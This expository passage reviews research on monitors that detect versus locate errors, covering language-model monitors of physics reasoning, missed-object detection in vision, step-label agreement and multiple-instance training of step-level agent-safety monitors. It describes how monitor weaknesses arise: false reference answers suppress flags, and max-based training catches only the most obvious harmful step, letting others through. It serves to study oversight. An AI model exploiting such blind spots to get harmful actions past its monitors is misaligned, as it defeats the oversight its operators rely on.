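A monitor can become much better at detecting that an error exists while hardly improving at locating it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this on 237 step-by-step solutions by three language models to 79 hard physics questions. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Physicists and two language models, one of which had also written some of the solutions, identified the first false step in each flawed solution.

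Eight monitors looked for errors, with and without the correct final answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Errors for which the monitor named the exact step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Errors for which it named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |

A rule that compares only the final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. It would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers and flag none of the sound ones, but it would miss all 24 hidden errors and couldn't identify the faulty step in any solution.

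The monitors seem to have relied partly on the same comparison. Knowing the correct answer raised their recall by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer, it changed recall by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no sign that it helped.

The team then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers, without changing the solutions. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact faulty step without a reference. With the matching false answer, the monitors passed the solution as sound in 98 of those cases.

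False references also produced false alarms. Monitors flagged sound solutions 58.0 percentage points more often when the reference contradicted them, and in 82.9% of the new alarms they placed the error in a step before the conclusion. A reviewer would have received a specific complaint about reasoning labeled as sound.

People want to monitor reasoning partly to catch bad processes that produce acceptable results, and comparing answers fails in those cases, even though it is reasonable for a monitor to give weight to an answer it has been told is correct. Stronger monitors were vulnerable too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when it had no reference answer, and 19.2% when it had a false reference answer that matched the solution's. The errors were ordinary mistakes, and only two of the 24 hidden ones undermined the main argument, so the experiment doesn't measure how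 well monitors catch deliberate deception.

For these reasons, designers have to measure localisation separately from detection. The share of errors that a monitor both flags and places correctly is

exact localisation = recall × share of caught errors placed at the right step.

When the monitors in the physics test named a step for a real error, they chose the right step about 42% of the time without access to the correct answer and 45% with it. Most of the rise from 26.1% to 37.9% therefore came from flagging more errors, although the additional errors may have been harder to locate.

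Designers should also compare the score with that of random guessing. In a ten-step solution, a random guess at the faulty step is right 10% of the time and within one step 28% of the time. In the physics test, accepting near misses raised the expected score for random guessing by more than it raised the monitors' scores, so the monitors' higher scores aren't evidence that they were nearly right.

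### Why overlooked objects are hard to locate

A monitor can score the box an object detector draws around a shadow, but if the detector overlooks a person, there is no box to score. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) estimates how likely each predicted box is to have the wrong class or position, to be a duplicate, or to contain only background. It uses these estimates, which leave out missed objects, to choose images for retraining. Adding the detector's internal features made it easier to identify faulty boxes in 15 of 16 tests.

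People checking a dataset face the same imbalance. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that it is easier to confirm that an existing box contains a pedestrian than to find a pedestrian the annotators missed.

Some missed objects leave traces inside the detector. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies which component of the detector caused each miss. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) highlights the parts of an image that support a given box, even one the detector never produced. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector picked up useful features but lost the object at a later stage. Both methods need the object's true position, so they can help engineers repair a detector but can't raise an alarm while it is running.

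#### Risk maps

A monitor in use can instead score regions of the image. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), an early example, uses a traffic-sign detector's own features to find places where the detector has missed a sign.

Riedlinger and Maag (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector that treats the centres of objects as random points, which lets it estimate the probability that a region is empty. In the simplest such model, a Poisson process, a region with an expected number of objects Λ is empty with probability e^(−Λ). If Λ is 0.05, that probability is 95%, but a stretch of road made up of 20 such regions has an expected count of 1, so the probability that all of it is clear is 37%. These estimates are useful for a car choosing a path, but the method requires a new detector, and it estimates where objects are rather than where an existing detector has missed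 them.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) tested a monitor that predicts errors in a robot's distance estimates. The researchers grouped the cases that the monitor flagged in test data and found that the most common causes were dark edges at the bottom of walls, and reflections or glare. Engineers can use such a result to decide what to fix, although an error in distance isn't the same as a missed object.

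#### A second detector

If a second detector finds a person where the first found nobody, its bounding box shows where the failure may be. Either the first detector missed someone or the second made a mistake, and a human reviewer or a third check has to determine which. The method works only if the two detectors have different weaknesses.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because it found that a detector's misses clustered in particular parts of a scene. It tested Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes, by inserting artificial objects at random places on the street and mapping where the detector found them. The misses clustered even when the inserted object was always a robot, and in one scene the detector consistently overlooked objects in the same region.

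Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of people. If their misses are independent, the second finds 80% of the people the first misses. If both always fail in a region that contains 10% of the people, and their other misses are independent, the second finds only about 44% of the people the first misses. The Grounding DINO test covered only one detector, so it can't show how often two detectors share such regions.

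Earlier or later images can serve the same purpose as a second detector. *Failing to Learn* (2017) finds failures in self-driving cars' detectors by using spatial and temporal information that single-image detectors ignore. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the frames before and after the current one but misses them in the current one, the position of the missing box is easy to estimate. If it misses the pedestrian in every frame, there are no detections from which to make that estimate.

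### What finer labels cost

Step labels take a lot of work. In the physics study, physicists labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions because the team lacked the resources for the rest. Even careful annotators often chose different steps. The table compares their agreement with that of DreamGuard's two reviewers on two sets of agent runs.

| Labels compared | Same step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
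| Two reviewers, AgentDojo runs | 88.1% | 95.1% |
| Two reviewers, ASSE-Security runs | 79.6% | 89.6% |
| Pairs of people, physics pilot study | 43.4% | 64.3% |
| Physicists and language models, main physics study | 51.4% | not reported |

An agent's actions are easier to tell apart than the claims in an argument, which probably explains much of the difference. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 propose labels before people reviewed them, and starting from the same labels can raise agreement.

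Uncertain labels make localisation scores hard to interpret. When the monitors had the correct answer, they located the exact step of 63.2% of errors in the 19 physics solutions where the physicists, the language models and the final label all named the same step, compared with 37.9% across all the flawed solutions. Clear errors are probably easier to find, but some of the monitors' apparent mistakes may also be due to wrong labels.

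Language models make labels cheaper but don't remove this uncertainty. GLM-5.1 wrote StepGen's runs, labelled their steps and judged their quality, so the same error about a risk could pass through all three stages. The examples that StepGen kept also cover risks unevenly. Instructions planted in outside content account for 62.9% of them, and malicious requests or jailbreaks for 2.2%.

### Learning locations from coarse labels

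Designers who can afford only whole-run labels can still try to train a monitor that scores steps. This is the multiple-instance learning described earlier, with runs as the groups and steps as their members. The monitor gives each step *i* a probability *p_i* of being unsafe and uses the highest one as the score for the run. The training loss is

−log(max *p_i*) for an unsafe run, and −log(1 − max *p_i*) for a safe run.

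The labels don't identify the faulty step, but every step in a safe run has to score low. Over many runs, the high scores therefore tend to go to actions that occur only in unsafe runs.

The trouble is that one high score is enough. Suppose an unsafe run contains three harmful steps, which the monitor scores at 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05. The loss is about 0.05. Raising the second score to 0.90 would find another failure, but the loss would stay the same because the maximum hasn't changed. A softer rule scores the run as

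1 − (1 − *p_1*)(1 − *p_2*)(1 − *p_3*),

which gives a loss of 0.044 before the change and 0.005 after it. Training now has some reason to find the second failure, but a very weak one. The monitor may therefore learn to recognise only the most obvious failure in each run, and if an alarm blocks a single action, the other two harmful actions will go ahead.

The most obvious sign that a run is unsafe may not be a failure. If most unsafe runs begin with a suspicious request, a monitor can fit the labels as well by scoring the request highly as by scoring the harmful action highly. In pairs of runs like StepGen's, the safe run contains the same request, so scoring it highly no longer fits the labels. Similarly, a monitor for photographs that has learned to recognise crowds could highlight the crowd instead of the person the detector overlooked.

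A monitor can still learn a good deal about when to stop an agent from coarse feedback. The StepSafe team compared reward methods without the other stages of StepSafe's training. Recall minus FPR was 39.6 percentage points with one reward per run and 41.2 with the best version of step rewards. But this measure needs only one alarm per unsafe run, so a monitor that finds only the most obvious failure would get full credit.
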